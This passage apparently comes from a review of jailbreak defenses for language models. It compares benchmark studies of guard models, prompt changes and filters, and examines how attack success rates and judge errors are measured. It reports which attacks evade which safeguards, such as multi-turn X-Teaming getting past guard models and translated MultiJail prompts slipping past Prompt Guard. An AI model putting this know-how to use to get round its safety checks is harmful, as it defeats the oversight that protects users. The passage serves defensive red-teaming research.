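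The argument also doesn't support Mitra's remedy, a later probe on activations from the first five tokens of the answer. Mitra calls this probe the argument's "constructive contrapositive", but the contrapositive is only that if a defense acts, the activation didn't match the harmless reference. It doesn't imply that activations from those five tokens are more revealing. The later probe also applies a threshold to activations from one layer, and an attacker who keeps its score low will get past it. Reading the answer can still help, as it does for output guards, but an attacker can delay the harmful content until after the fifth token.

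One of Mitra's methods would help settle the empirical question, and it doesn't depend on the faulty code. It pairs each prefilled attack with a harmless request that has the same prefilled words. A defense that acts only on the harmful request is responding to the request, while one that acts on both is probably responding to the prefilled words.

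## What do the broad tests of attacks against defenses show?

Four research groups have each tested many attacks against a range of defenses under one set of rules. They could build on HarmBench and JailbreakBench, which gave researchers standard lists of harmful requests in 2024.

*PandaGuard* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) covers by far the most models. Wang and colleagues tested guardrails in their SoK ("systematization of knowledge", a survey that organizes a field). A second SoK, *Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks* (Feiyue Xu, Hongsheng Hu and colleagues, 2026), introduces a test framework called Security Cube. Luo and Han designed CASCADE to find out which defenses work well together.

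| Study | Models | Attacks | Defenses | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PandaGuard | 49 | 19 | 12 built in, 9 in the benchmark | Three language models and a refusal-phrase rule |
| Guardrail SoK | 2 | 9 | 9, in 13 configurations | GPT-4o |
| Security Cube | 10 | 13 | 5 | Four automated judges |
| CASCADE | 9, of which 2 in the main defense tests | 19, of which 5 against defenses | 15, of which 11 against attacks | HarmBench's judge model |

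### Which families do the studies cover?

The next table groups the defenses into the families described earlier. For Security Cube, it lists examples from the paper's survey, which covers many more defenses than the paper tests.

| Family | PandaGuard | Guardrail SoK | Security Cube (surveyed) | CASCADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt changes | Reminders, refusal examples, paraphrasing, SmoothLLM and others | SmoothLLM | Self-reminder, SmoothLLM | Reminder, refusal examples, optimized suffixes, SmoothLLM |
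| Text filters | Perplexity | Perplexity | Perplexity, erase-and-check | Perplexity |
| Decoding | – | – | SafeDecoding | – |
| Guard models | – | Llama Guard, WildGuard, Prompt Guard, GuardReasoner | Llama Guard | Llama Guard 3, WildGuard, gpt-oss-safeguard and others |
| Steering | Jailbreak Antidote (built in) | – | JBShield | – |
| Probes | – | – | Hidden State Guard | – |
| Constitutional classifiers | – | – | – | – |

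Security Cube's five defenses are meant to cover five categories: input filters, system prompts, fine-tuning, methods that act during generation, and output filters. Each category presumably gets one defense, and the fine-tuned one isn't an inference-time method. A single defense would then represent all methods that act during generation, although methods such as SafeDecoding and JBShield have little in common.

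The other three studies didn't test attacks against decoding methods, probes or constitutional classifiers. Wang and colleagues include Constitutional Classifiers in their survey but not in their experiments. The closest thing to a constitutional classifier in CASCADE is gpt-oss-safeguard, which takes a written policy as input. PandaGuard's software includes Jailbreak Antidote, a steering method, but the discussion of the benchmark results doesn't mention it, and the method can't run on closed models such as GPT-4o.

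The guardrail SoK tests two methods that use the model's internals, GradSafe and Gradient Cuff. Both use gradients, which measure how a small change in the model's weights or input would change its output. Computing gradients requires extra work that a probe doesn't need, so their results are weak evidence of how well probes work.

PandaGuard, the study with the most models, also leaves out guard models like Llama Guard, the family that does best in CASCADE.

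### The choice of model can matter more than the defense

Shen and colleagues attacked each model with 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench. An attack counted as successful only if the judge rated the answer 10 out of 10 for harm. Wherever an attack or defense needed a second language model, they used Llama 3.1 8B. Using the same model throughout keeps a method from scoring better just because its second model is stronger, but it may also make some defenses look weaker than they would with a stronger one.

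Without added defenses, attacks on Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o succeeded less than 3% of the time, while DeepSeek-R1 and the small Qwen3 1.7B were above 20%. Defenses usually cut a model's attack success rate (ASR) by between a third and a half. Even if a defense halved the ASR of a model that started above 20%, the result would still be above 10%, more than three times the rate for GPT-4o with no defense. Newer models weren't reliably safer, as Qwen3 models could do worse than the older Qwen2.5.

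All the defenses lowered the average attack success rate. The strongest were paraphrasing and a version of SmoothLLM that rewrites the prompt instead of adding typos. Voting over altered copies of the prompt used up to five times as many tokens as the undefended model, and some defenses lowered the quality of ordinary answers by up to 25%. Self-examination blocked many attacks but hurt ordinary answers, while the perplexity filter blocked fewer attacks but preserved ordinary answers. Shen and colleagues consider paraphrasing a practical compromise.

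The judges gave different counts of successful attacks. The rule that looks for refusal phrases agreed with the language-model judges barely more often than chance would predict, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.07 and 0.13 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The language-model judges agreed moderately well with one another.

### Each guardrail misses different attacks

Wang and colleagues focused on two open models, Llama 3 8B and Vicuna 13B, and counted an attack as successful if GPT-4o gave the answer the maximum harm score of 5. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) on Llama for some of the 13 configurations. "Public prompts" are jailbreaks collected from the internet, LLM-Fuzzer mutates existing jailbreaks, and DrAttack disguises a request by splitting it up. ActorAttack and X-Teaming are multi-turn attacks.

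| Guardrail | Public prompts | GCG | LLM-Fuzzer | DrAttack | ActorAttack | X-Teaming | Average of all nine attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 13% | 49% | 10% | 23% | 91% | 23.7% |
| Perplexity filter | 8% | 10% | 48% | 10% | 23% | 96% | 23.9% |
| SmoothLLM | 12% | 2% | 50% | 15% | 89% | 85% | 30.3% |
| Prompt Guard | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% | 23% | 91% | 16.3% |
| Gradient Cuff | 2% | 8% | 36% | 3% | 12% | 64% | 14.8% |
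| SelfDefend, intent version | 2% | 3% | 3% | 1% | 15% | 94% | 15.0% |
| WildGuard on the request | 0% | 2% | 0% | 8% | 15% | 96% | 14.3% |
| GuardReasoner on the request | 0% | 0% | 1% | 8% | 14% | 92% | 13.5% |
| GuardReasoner on the answer | 2% | 4% | 5% | 3% | 11% | 95% | 14.1% |

Prompt Guard, a classifier with only 86 million parameters, stops the first three attacks completely but has no effect on the other three. SelfDefend, which uses a second model to work out the user's intent, stops DrAttack almost completely.

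X-Teaming also distorts the averages. Running GuardReasoner on the request cuts the average across all nine attacks from 23.7% to 13.5%. Without X-Teaming, the average for the other eight falls from 15.2% to 3.7%.

SmoothLLM's poor average has a similar cause. Nearly all of the increase in its average attack success rate comes from ActorAttack, where success rises from 23% to 89%. The number of ActorAttack prompts that SmoothLLM let through equals the number that succeeded, though Llama had stopped most of them when undefended. The match may come from a fault in how the software handled conversations, so the result is weak evidence that SmoothLLM makes models less safe.

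The guard models also had drawbacks. GuardReasoner, which writes out its reasoning, needed the most memory and added a long delay when it checked the request. One version of SelfDefend flagged 22% of the harmless but risky-looking prompts in OR-Bench. WildGuard flagged more than 10% of them when it checked only the request. Checking the answer as well lowered this to less than 5% but took longer.

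Wang and colleagues also tested the guards that use language models against 203 prompt injections. None of the injections took control of a guard, for example by making it output "hello world" instead of a verdict, but the guards detected only a modest share of them.

### How CASCADE chooses attacks and defenses

Llama 3 refuses many attacks by itself, which makes it hard to see what a defense adds. Luo and Han therefore ran their main defense tests on Vicuna 7B and GPT-3.5, two older models that are easy to attack. There were too many combinations of defenses and attacks to test them all, so they narrowed both lists in four steps.

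1. They ran 19 attacks on six undefended models, with the same number of tries for every attack in a group. From each group they kept the most effective attacks. They dropped role-play prompts such as DAN altogether, because these did worse than plain harmful requests on GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.
2. They measured what each defense does to ordinary answers from Llama 3.1 8B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o, using AlpacaEval win rates. At each stage, they kept the four single defenses that did the least damage, and did the same for pairs and larger sets.
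3. They ran the remaining attacks against the remaining defenses, one stage at a time.
4. They combined the best defenses from different stages and repeated both the utility and the attack tests.

Five attacks survived the first step. Adaptive and DSN use optimized suffixes, refusal suppression restricts the style of the answer, SequentialBreak hides the request among other tasks, and ReNeLLM uses a language model to reword and nest it. (Despite its name, Adaptive is a fixed template and suffix here, so it isn't adaptive in the sense of being tuned against a defense.)

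CASCADE screens for utility first, so four of the 15 defenses were never tested against attacks: SmoothLLM, a prefix-based prompt defense, the windowed perplexity filter and OpenAI's moderation service. The results therefore show which defenses work best among those that do relatively little damage to ordinary answers, but not whether a more disruptive defense would have been much safer.

### Guard models against prompt changes

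The main measure of security is the percentage by which a defense reduces the attack success rate, averaged over the five attacks and two models. For example, a cut from 80% to 20% counts as a 75% reduction. Utility is also measured as a percentage change.

| Defense | Acts on | ASR reduction | Utility change |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | Request | 79.9% | −9.6% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | Request | 70.1% | −6.7% |
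| Prompt Guard 2 | Request | 54.0% | −0.8% |
| Perplexity filter | Request | 19.2% | −8.9% |
| Safety reminder | Prompt text | 18.1% | −6.7% |
| Ten refusal examples | Prompt text | 12.1% | −1.5% |
| RPO (optimized suffix) | Prompt text | 2.2% | −16.3% |
| Defensive Prompt Patch | Prompt text | 2.1% | −7.1% |
| WildGuard | Answer | 70.8% | −6.8% |
| GuardReasoner | Answer | 67.2% | −8.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Answer | 67.0% | −4.1% |
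| YuFeng-XGuard | Answer | 15.8% | −7.4% |

Six of the seven guard results are between 54% and 80%, while no single prompt change gets above 18%. The best combination of prompt changes, refusal examples followed by a reminder, reaches 30.5% and loses 13.9% of utility. Unlike prompt changes, guards need extra models, but Prompt Guard 2 is tiny and still does far better than any of the prompt changes, with the smallest loss of utility in the table.

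Adding a guard model doesn't guarantee protection. On GPT-3.5, the Adaptive attack still succeeded on 96% of goals with YuFeng-XGuard in place, compared with 4% with Llama Guard 3.

The two optimized defensive suffixes barely work, perhaps because they were tuned on other attacks. The perplexity filter's 19.2% comes almost entirely from catching DSN's unreadable suffixes. The filter makes no difference to three of the other attacks, and ReNeLLM does slightly better with it than without it.

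Yin and colleagues reported an 83% refusal rate for Llama Guard 3 on AlpacaEval. Luo and Han used instructions from the same benchmark and measured a utility loss of only 4.1%, so something was probably wrong with Yin and colleagues' setup.

Luo and Han compared four judge models' labels with their own on outputs from ten experiments. HarmBench's judge did best, agreeing with them on 82% of outputs from undefended models and 90% from defended ones. They had deliberately included experiments with questionable labels, so its usual accuracy may be higher. Even so, a gap between 5% and 7% ASR is weak evidence of a real difference. The gap between guards and prompt changes is far too wide for judge errors of this size to explain.

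### What combining defenses adds

Guards that check the request and guards that check the answer have different weaknesses. With Prompt Guard 2 and gpt-oss-safeguard checking the request, the ReNeLLM attack still succeeded on 48% of goals against Vicuna and 50% against GPT-3.5. With Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard checking the answer instead, ReNeLLM's success rate fell to 11% and 9%, but the SequentialBreak attack succeeded on 56% and 55% of goals.

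Using both pairs of guards cut ReNeLLM's success rate to 4% on each model, close to the 5% (48% of 11%) expected if the two pairs' misses were unrelated. Against SequentialBreak on Vicuna, the answer guards seem to have added nothing. The attack succeeded on 20% of goals with both pairs and 19% with the request guards alone, whereas unrelated misses would have given about 11%.

| Combination | ASR reduction | Utility change | Size of added models (billion parameters) | Added delay |
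|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two request guards (smallest) | 86.7% | −9.6% | 7.1 | −0.02 s |
| Three request guards | 94.2% | −9.9% | 27.1 | 0.27 s |
| Two request guards, two answer guards | 94.6% | −7.8% | 35.1 | 0.48 s |
| Two request guards, three answer guards | 95.9% | −8.2% | 43.1 | 2.60 s |
| The same five guards and a safety reminder | 97.4% | −9.2% | 43.1 | 2.16 s |

Luo and Han recommend the last combination for systems where security matters most. Its 9.2% utility loss corresponds to roughly seven points on win rates that average about 78%. They recommend the four-guard combination where answer quality matters more, and the smallest combination (Prompt Guard 2 and WildGuard) where memory is limited.

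Three guards on the request already give a 94.2% reduction, almost the same as with four guards split between request and answer. Splitting the guards mainly reduces the loss of utility, which is a good reason to do it but a weaker result than one might expect from the 97.4% figure.

Some of the two-stage results also look wrong. Adaptive never succeeded against the two request guards alone, but it succeeded on 3% of goals on both models when the two answer guards were added. An extra check can't let through a prompt that an earlier check has already blocked, and Adaptive's prompts don't change between runs. Refusal suppression shows the same pattern. Setting these cases to zero would raise the four-guard figure by only about one point, but the same fault may have affected SequentialBreak.

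That might explain the reminder's strange effect. Alone, it left SequentialBreak at 96% on Vicuna and 98% on GPT-3.5. Added to the five guards, it appeared to cut the attack from 19% to 5% on Vicuna and from 15% to 6% on GPT-3.5. The reminder may change the answers so that the guards recognize them more easily, or the runs without it may be faulty. Luo and Han acknowledge that defenses can interact, so choosing the best ones stage by stage can miss the best overall combination.

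### Do the combinations work on newer models?

Luo and Han then tested their three recommendations on GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. They used the same five attacks but took 200 goals from HarmBench, only 13.5% of which overlap with the earlier goals. They also measured how many of XSTest's 250 harmless prompts the system rejected. Neither model rejected any of these prompts without the defenses.

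| Combination | GPT-5.4 mini: ASR reduction | Utility change | XSTest rejected | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite: ASR reduction | Utility change | XSTest rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five guards and a reminder | 100% | +1.4% | 7.6% | 96.3% | −0.5% | 8.0% |
| Four guards | 92.3% | −1.9% | 8.0% | 96.1% | −2.5% | 7.2% |
| Two request guards | 90.4% | −6.3% | 1.2% | 84.8% | −10.1% | 1.2% |

The security results hold up well, but the 100% figure is less informative than it looks because GPT-5.4 mini resisted three of the five attacks at least 92% of the time even without defenses. Gemini is a harder test because, without defenses, three attacks succeeded against it more than 90% of the time. The strongest combination of defenses stopped two of them completely, but SequentialBreak still succeeded 16.5% of the time.

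Averaging percentage reductions also hides a large difference on GPT-5.4 mini. Across all five attacks, three attempts succeeded against the four-guard combination and 44 against the two-guard one, yet their scores are 92.3% and 90.4%. DSN succeeded on only four goals without a defense, so the one DSN success against the four guards lowers their reduction for that attack by 25 percentage points. The 43 ReNeLLM successes against the two guards lower their reduction for that attack by less than 50 points.

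The improvement in utility is harder to believe. In the first test, Prompt Guard 2 and gpt-oss-safeguard alone reduced utility by 7%. In this test, the same two guards and two more reduced it by about 2%. A guard that reads only the request should reject much the same AlpacaEval instructions whichever model it protects. Luo and Han suggest that the reminder led GPT-5.4 mini to give clearer answers, but the four-guard combination has no reminder.

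Rejecting about 8% of XSTest prompts isn't trivial either. Luo and Han attribute these refusals to extreme cases, such as questions about a fictional character's credit card details, and point out that AlpacaEval scores stayed high. But AlpacaEval has few such prompts, so a high score can't rule out over-refusal.

### Conversations and attackers who adapt

All of CASCADE's attacks have to work in a single message, so there is no reason to expect a 97.4% reduction against attacks that take several turns. In the guardrail SoK, X-Teaming, which plans and revises an attack over several turns, succeeded 91% of the time on undefended Llama 3 and 92–96% of the time with WildGuard or GuardReasoner in place, even when these guards could read the conversation. Only Gradient Cuff lowered the success rate substantially, to 64%.

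Luo and Han also chose their attacks by how well they worked on models without defenses. An attack that works only fairly well on an undefended model may be very good at getting past a guard. MultiJail, which translates the request into other languages, is a possible example. It succeeded on 100% of goals on Vicuna and 95% on GPT-3.5, but Luo and Han left it out of the defense tests because SequentialBreak, an attack in the same group, did better. In the guardrail SoK, Prompt Guard let through all 315 MultiJail prompts in Bengali, and WildGuard let through 80% of them when it read only the request. For systems with little memory, CASCADE recommends combining WildGuard with a newer version of Prompt Guard, both reading only the request.

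Luo and Han acknowledge this limitation. They argue that attacks picked to beat particular defenses would make those defenses look unfairly bad, and that running all 19 attacks against everything would have cost too much. Both points are reasonable, but CASCADE still measures protection only against attackers who don't know which defenses are in use.

Wang and colleagues go a little further by using TAP, LLM-Fuzzer and X-Teaming, which revise their prompts in response to the system they are attacking, so each defense faced different prompts. These attacks are still weaker than one designed around a particular guard. The tests also omit prefilling, because Security Cube's threat model rules it out and CASCADE's attacker controls only the user's message.

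### What Security Cube adds to success rates

Feiyue Xu and colleagues argue that an average success rate leaves out too much. Of the 28 earlier benchmarks, frameworks and surveys they reviewed, 20 judged attacks by this number alone. Security Cube adds other measures, including how much an attack's success rate varies across harmful requests. Suppose one attack works every time on half the requests and never on the rest, while a second works half the time on every request. Both have an ASR of 50%, but the standard deviation across requests is 50 points for the first and zero for the second.

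Another measure shows whether an attack works on many models or only a few. It takes each model's share of the attack's total success, squares the shares and adds them up. If an attack succeeds 40% of the time on each of two models, the result is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. If it succeeds 80% of the time on one and never on the other, the result is 1.

Security Cube reports that these measures often contradict conclusions based on ASR alone. But for defenses it uses the same three broad criteria as the other studies: the reduction in ASR, the effect on ordinary tasks, and the use of tokens, time and memory. It also covers only five defenses, so it provides little evidence about which method within a family is best.

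### When developers test their own defense

Most new defenses come with a comparison run by their developers, as AlcaTRAz did in September 2026. Such a comparison can show whether the new method beats particular rivals on the same models and attacks, with the same judge. It can also show which parts of the method matter, if the developers remove them one at a time.

A comparison run by a method's own developers can't show that the rival methods were at their best, because developers know how to tune their own method but may run rivals only on default settings. On Gemma 2 9B, for example, CAST lost to each paper's new method in both the AlphaSteer and TERM papers, but by a much wider margin in the TERM paper. Developers also choose the attacks, and they have little incentive to look for one that breaks their own defense.

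Broad studies reduce this problem but don't eliminate it. Five of the guardrail SoK's six authors also worked on SelfDefend, one version of which came third in their overall ranking. Members of the PandaGuard team developed Jailbreak Antidote, the steering method built into PandaGuard. There's no sign that either group favored its own method, but neither comparison is fully independent. None of the defenses in CASCADE is by Luo or Han.

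### Is it true that no defense is best everywhere?

PandaGuard, the guardrail SoK and CASCADE all conclude that no single defense is best. Their agreement is encouraging because they used different models, attacks and judges. But part of the agreement comes from the number of criteria, since any experiment would be unlikely to find one defense that is best on security, speed, memory and false alarms at once.

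The guardrail SoK's overall ranking depends heavily on how it weights these criteria. Wang and colleagues average five measures (delay, memory, false positives, ASR and the share of attacks the guardrail admits), after rescaling each so that the best guardrail gets 1 and the worst gets 0. Prompt Guard comes first with 0.83. GuardReasoner has the lowest ASR when it checks the request, but in that setup it comes last with 0.51, behind even the perplexity filter, because it is slow and large. If only ASR and false positives counted, GuardReasoner checking the answer would move from eleventh place to first.

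Even on security alone, no single defense does best against every attack in these tests. In the guardrail SoK, different guardrails do best against DrAttack, ActorAttack and X-Teaming. In CASCADE, running WildGuard on the request is the best single defense against SequentialBreak, but on Vicuna it lets ReNeLLM through on 60% of goals, compared with 38% when WildGuard runs on the answer.

Exact rankings vary much more between studies. GuardReasoner slightly outperforms WildGuard in the guardrail SoK, whether they read the request or the answer, but WildGuard is slightly ahead on answers in CASCADE. When Llama Guard reads the answer, it cuts average ASR by 5% in the SoK and by 67% in CASCADE. The SoK tested the original Llama Guard on a model that already refused most attacks, while CASCADE tested Llama Guard 3 on two models that refused few.

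A few broader patterns hold across the different setups. The perplexity filter gives weak protection in all three studies. Good guard models stop more attacks than SmoothLLM in the SoK and more than reminders or defensive suffixes in CASCADE. It is unclear whether they would also outperform paraphrasing, the compromise that Shen and colleagues favor, because PandaGuard includes no guard models and CASCADE doesn't test paraphrasing.

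## When can two attack success rates be compared?

Llama Guard cut the average attack success rate (ASR) by 5% in one broad study and by 67% in another, but the two studies used different models and different versions of the guard. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that many published ASR comparisons involve mismatches like these. It also gives two conditions under which a comparison is sound.

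### What an ASR estimates

Their analogy is a clinical trial. Suppose 65% of patients survive for three years on a new treatment and 40% on the standard one. The doctors care about future patients, so they treat these percentages as estimates of survival rates in a wider population. If they had measured two-year survival for the new treatment and three-year survival for the standard one, the comparison would be meaningless however many patients took part.

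An ASR is an estimate, and the threat model determines what it estimates. In Chouldechova and colleagues' definition, the threat model also specifies which answers count as harmful and which harmful requests attackers are likely to make. Researchers must also decide how to combine the results of individual attempts into a single rate.

Two ASRs are comparable if they estimate quantities worth comparing (conceptual coherence) and each does so accurately (measurement validity). The trial that compares two-year survival with three-year survival lacks conceptual coherence. A trial that follows both groups for three years but loses track of patients who die lacks measurement validity.

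### One answer or 392

In one of the paper's examples, Huang and colleagues compared two attacks on Llama 2 13B. They reported an ASR of 89% for their own attack, Generation Exploitation, and 31% for GCG. Generation Exploitation varies the settings that control how the software picks each token. Huang and colleagues used 49 settings and generated eight answers with each, for a total of 392 answers per request. A scoring model then chose the most harmful-looking answer for the judge. For GCG, they generated only one answer per request.

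A request with a 1% chance of success per answer has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 answers. The gap between 89% and 31% is therefore weak evidence that Generation Exploitation is the stronger attack. When Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment, the success rate for a single answer stayed near 20% with almost all settings. The rate rose mainly when they generated many answers and counted the attack as a success if any of them succeeded.

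Luo and Han distinguish three common formulas for ASR:

average ASR = successful attempts / all attempts

ASR@N = goals with at least one success in N attempts / all goals

ensemble ASR = goals on which at least one variant of the attack succeeds / all goals

Suppose an attacker has ten goals and makes five attempts at each. Exactly one attempt succeeds for each of four goals, and all other attempts fail. The average ASR is 4/50, or 8%, but ASR@5 is 4/10, or 40%. Now suppose the attack has three variants, such as translations into three languages, and each works on only two goals, both of which the others miss. The ensemble ASR is 60%, although each variant's ASR is 20%. Some researchers use "Top-1" for success by any variant, which would be 60% here, and others use it for the best single variant, which would be 20%.

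The number of attempts can greatly change the ASR. If each attempt against a defense has an independent 5% chance of success, the ASR is 5% with one attempt, about 54% with 15 (1 − 0.95¹⁵), and about 98% with 80.

In practice, some goals are much easier than others, so ASRs rise less predictably. Luo and Han sent models 100 harmful requests with no jailbreak and repeated each one up to 80 times. The table shows the share of requests that succeeded at least once.

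| Model | 5 attempts | 15 attempts | 36 attempts | 80 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 58% | 83% | 94% | 98% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46% | 56% | 63% | 67% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16% | 22% | 26% | 27% |
| GPT-4o | 7% | 7% | 8% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5% | 5% | 6% | 9% |

GPT-4o's ASR was 7% at five attempts and only 11% at 80. If all requests were equally likely to succeed, 7% at five attempts would mean a chance of about 1.4% per attempt, and the rate at 80 would be 69%. The actual rate was presumably lower because a few requests succeed often and most almost never do. Without results for each request, a reader can't convert an ASR at five attempts into one at 80.

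The table also shows that repeating plain requests can produce a high ASR without any jailbreak. On Vicuna, four attacks that use a language model to write prompts succeeded on 70–91% of goals with 80 attempts per goal, which is worse than the plain requests. Chouldechova and colleagues found a similar result on Llama 2 7B, where 50 repetitions of plain requests gave an ASR of 83%. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study by Chu and colleagues reached 88% on the same model, though the two studies used different judges. When an attack gets many attempts, a high ASR may therefore be due more to repetition than to the jailbreak.

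### Harmless requests and useless answers

Even with the same number of attempts, an ASR can mislead if the "harmful" requests aren't harmful. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 requests that were supposed to violate AI companies' policies. Undefended models answered between 31% and 52% of them with no jailbreak. One request was for tips on using adult dating apps, which no reasonable policy forbids.

Chu and colleagues reported an ASR above 80% for requests about political activities on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, as evidence that the models broke OpenAI's rules. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests in this category against the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time. They found one clear violation, seven borderline cases and two plainly allowed requests. Several asked only whether the model could do something, such as write campaign material, without asking it to do so.

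On test sets like this one, a guard can score better by over-refusing. Suppose 30 of 100 supposedly harmful requests are harmless. A perfect guard blocks the 70 harmful ones and lets the model answer the rest, so its ASR is 30%, while a guard that blocks everything gets 0%. More widely used test sets may have a milder version of this problem. Luo and Han suspect that newer models answer some plain JailbreakBench requests because current policies no longer forbid them.

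The choice of requests also affects comparisons between kinds of harm. If the requests about fraud are blunt and those about hacking are subtle, a defense may seem worse at stopping hacking only because that test was harder.

Papers also differ in which answers they count as successful attacks. Suppose a model writes a phishing email that doesn't ask for the password. One judge might count this as a success because the model complied, while another might count it as a failure because the email is useless. *Constitutional Classifiers* counted an answer as a success only if it had at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which checks automated judges against human labels, counts an answer as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if the instructions wouldn't work.

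Either rule can be reasonable, since willingness to help is a warning sign and usefulness is closer to the danger itself. The choice matters for methods such as steering, which can leave a model willing to comply but too incoherent to help. A compliance rule would count those answers as successful attacks, while a usefulness rule would count them as attacks the defense stopped. *A Coin Flip for Safety* cites earlier research in which a large fraction of supposed jailbreaks contained invented or practically useless instructions.

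### How judges' mistakes change the rate

Once researchers have defined success, the judge still has to recognize it. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge finds, and FPR the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. On average,

measured ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Suppose 1% of attacks succeed, and the judge counts 90% of the successful attacks and 3% of the failed ones as successes. Out of 10,000 attacks, it counts 90 of the 100 that succeed and 297 of the 9,900 that fail. The measured ASR is 387/10,000, or about 3.9%, and more than three quarters of the counted successes are failed attacks.

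A judge with the same accuracy on two systems can still make one look safer than the other. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks succeed half the time on both systems, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. But it counts more failed attacks as successes on one system and misses more successful attacks on the other, so the measured ASRs are 60% and 46%.

Judges' mistakes also accumulate over repeated attempts. If a defense stops every attack but the judge wrongly marks 3% of failed attempts as successes, the measured ASR is 3% with one attempt. If the mistakes are independent and one marked success is enough for the attack to count as successful, the ASR rises to 37% with 15 attempts and 91% with 80. Real mistakes are unlikely to be fully independent, since a judge that recognizes a plain refusal once will probably recognize it again, but they still inflate the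 ASR.

One comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety* includes Best-of-N, an attack that makes up to 10,000 randomly altered attempts at each request. Best-of-N had the highest measured ASR, but it ranked lowest when the researchers multiplied each attack's ASR by the share of flagged answers that people also rated harmful.

### How much do judges disagree?

In that study, people labeled 6,642 answers produced by five kinds of attack on four open models. Four judges, including HarmBench's judge and Llama Guard 3, did only slightly better than chance on average. HarmBench's judge was right on as few as 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers to plain harmful requests and on up to 58% of Gemma 27B's. Combining the judges didn't solve the problem, because on some requests nearly all of them agreed on the wrong verdict.

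These figures seem to conflict with the 82–90% agreement that Luo and Han found between HarmBench's judge and their own labels. The results probably differ because *A Coin Flip for Safety* covers only answers that another automated judge had flagged as harmful, which removes most of the easy refusals. The researchers also balanced the harmful and harmless answers before measuring accuracy. Suppose 80 of 100 answers are obvious refusals and the judge gets all of them right, but only half of the other 20. Its accuracy is 90% overall but 50% on the difficult answers, which may still decide which defense has the lower ASR.

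Other recent results fall between these extremes. In *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn attacks, the ASRs from two newer judges, Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard, differed by about 30% on two of the models tested. *ShallowDefend* (2026), which proposes a defense against multi-turn attacks, found only moderate correlation between judges' verdicts on individual answers. For every defense, Shen and colleagues got higher ASRs from a judge that looks for refusal phrases than from language-model judges. The language-model judges agreed more about sexual content and harassment than about malware and economic harm, where the line between education and assistance is less clear.

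### Does the ranking change with the judge?

Disagreement about ASR levels would matter less if all judges ranked defenses in the same order, but judges can rank models differently. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a test in which a rule-based judge gave an attack an ASR of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A ChatGPT judge gave 64% and 36%, which reverses the order. Correcting for judge error can also reorder attacks, as it did when Best-of-N fell from first to last.

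There is less evidence for defenses, and it is less worrying. *Membrane* (2026), which proposes a defense for AI agents (models that carry out tasks with tools), reran all 14,584 of its stored judgments with a second judge, GPT-5 Mini. On AgentHarm, a set of harmful tasks for agents, the two judges agreed more than 99.6% of the time for every system. No ASR changed by more than 0.3 percentage points, and the ranking by F1 score stayed the same.

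This stability arises because a run on AgentHarm ends when a guard blocks the task, before the agent uses any tool, so the judge has nothing to interpret. In its main comparison of guards, *Membrane* uses no judge and counts every harmful prompt that a guard admits as a successful attack. The result is therefore a pass guardrail rate, not an ASR based on answers.

Results for guards may not carry over to steering or prompt changes, because under those methods the model still writes an answer that a judge must interpret. *A Coin Flip for Safety* tested no defenses but warns that garbled text from a defense could make judges even less reliable. Luo and Han acknowledge that errors by their judge may have biased their ranking.

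### What do zero successes prove?

If a defense stops every attack in a test, its true ASR could still be above zero. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses a statistical result from 1983 to calculate how far above. With no successes in n independent attempts,

upper bound on the true rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

at 95% confidence. The table applies this formula to four sample sizes. The last column shows how often a system with a true rate of 0.1% would also produce no successes.

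| Attempts, none successful | Upper bound on true rate | Chance of no successes if the true rate is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 7.2% | 96% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 90% |
| 520 | 0.57% | 59% |
| 2,100 | 0.14% | 12% |

Many of the 0% attack success rates in studies of defenses come from tests of only about 100 requests. AlphaSteer, for example, reduced AutoDAN's success rate to 0% on Qwen2.5 7B and 2% on Gemma 2 9B, using 100 requests per model. Even if the true rate were 2% on both models, a test of 100 requests would produce a 0% result 13% of the time. The difference is therefore weak evidence that AlphaSteer works better on Qwen.

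Kaur agrees with the criticisms of ASR comparisons but rejects the conclusion that safety tests are nearly worthless. Suppose an unsafe system fails on 1% of requests and an acceptable one on 0.5%. Seeing no failures in 520 attempts would be about 14 times as likely with the acceptable system, which is strong evidence. If the rates were 0.1% and 0.05%, it would be only 1.3 times as likely. A test of this size can therefore provide useful evidence about common failures but very little about rare ones.

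The calculation assumes independent attempts, but test sets often contain many versions of the same request. If 520 requests come in groups of ten similar requests, and outcomes within each group have a correlation of 0.1, they provide about as much information as 274 independent requests. The bound also applies only to the kinds of request in the test. If every attempt with a GCG suffix failed, that would set no limit on the success rate of a multi-turn attack such as Crescendo.

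Counting attempts is even harder when attackers adapt. Kaur argues that an expert who sends 100 messages, each based on the previous replies, has completed one trial, since the messages aren't independent. By that rule, the 198,000 attempts on Anthropic's final classifier system amount to far fewer trials.

The value of a failed attack as evidence of safety also depends on the attackers' skill. If a team can break 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones, its failure to break a system is 9 times as likely if the system is acceptable as if it is unsafe. If the team can break 85% of acceptable systems instead, its failure is only 1.5 times as likely. Testers therefore need to know how often the same team breaks systems of known quality, because otherwise it is hard to tell a strong defense from a weak attack.

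### Are relative reductions more reliable?

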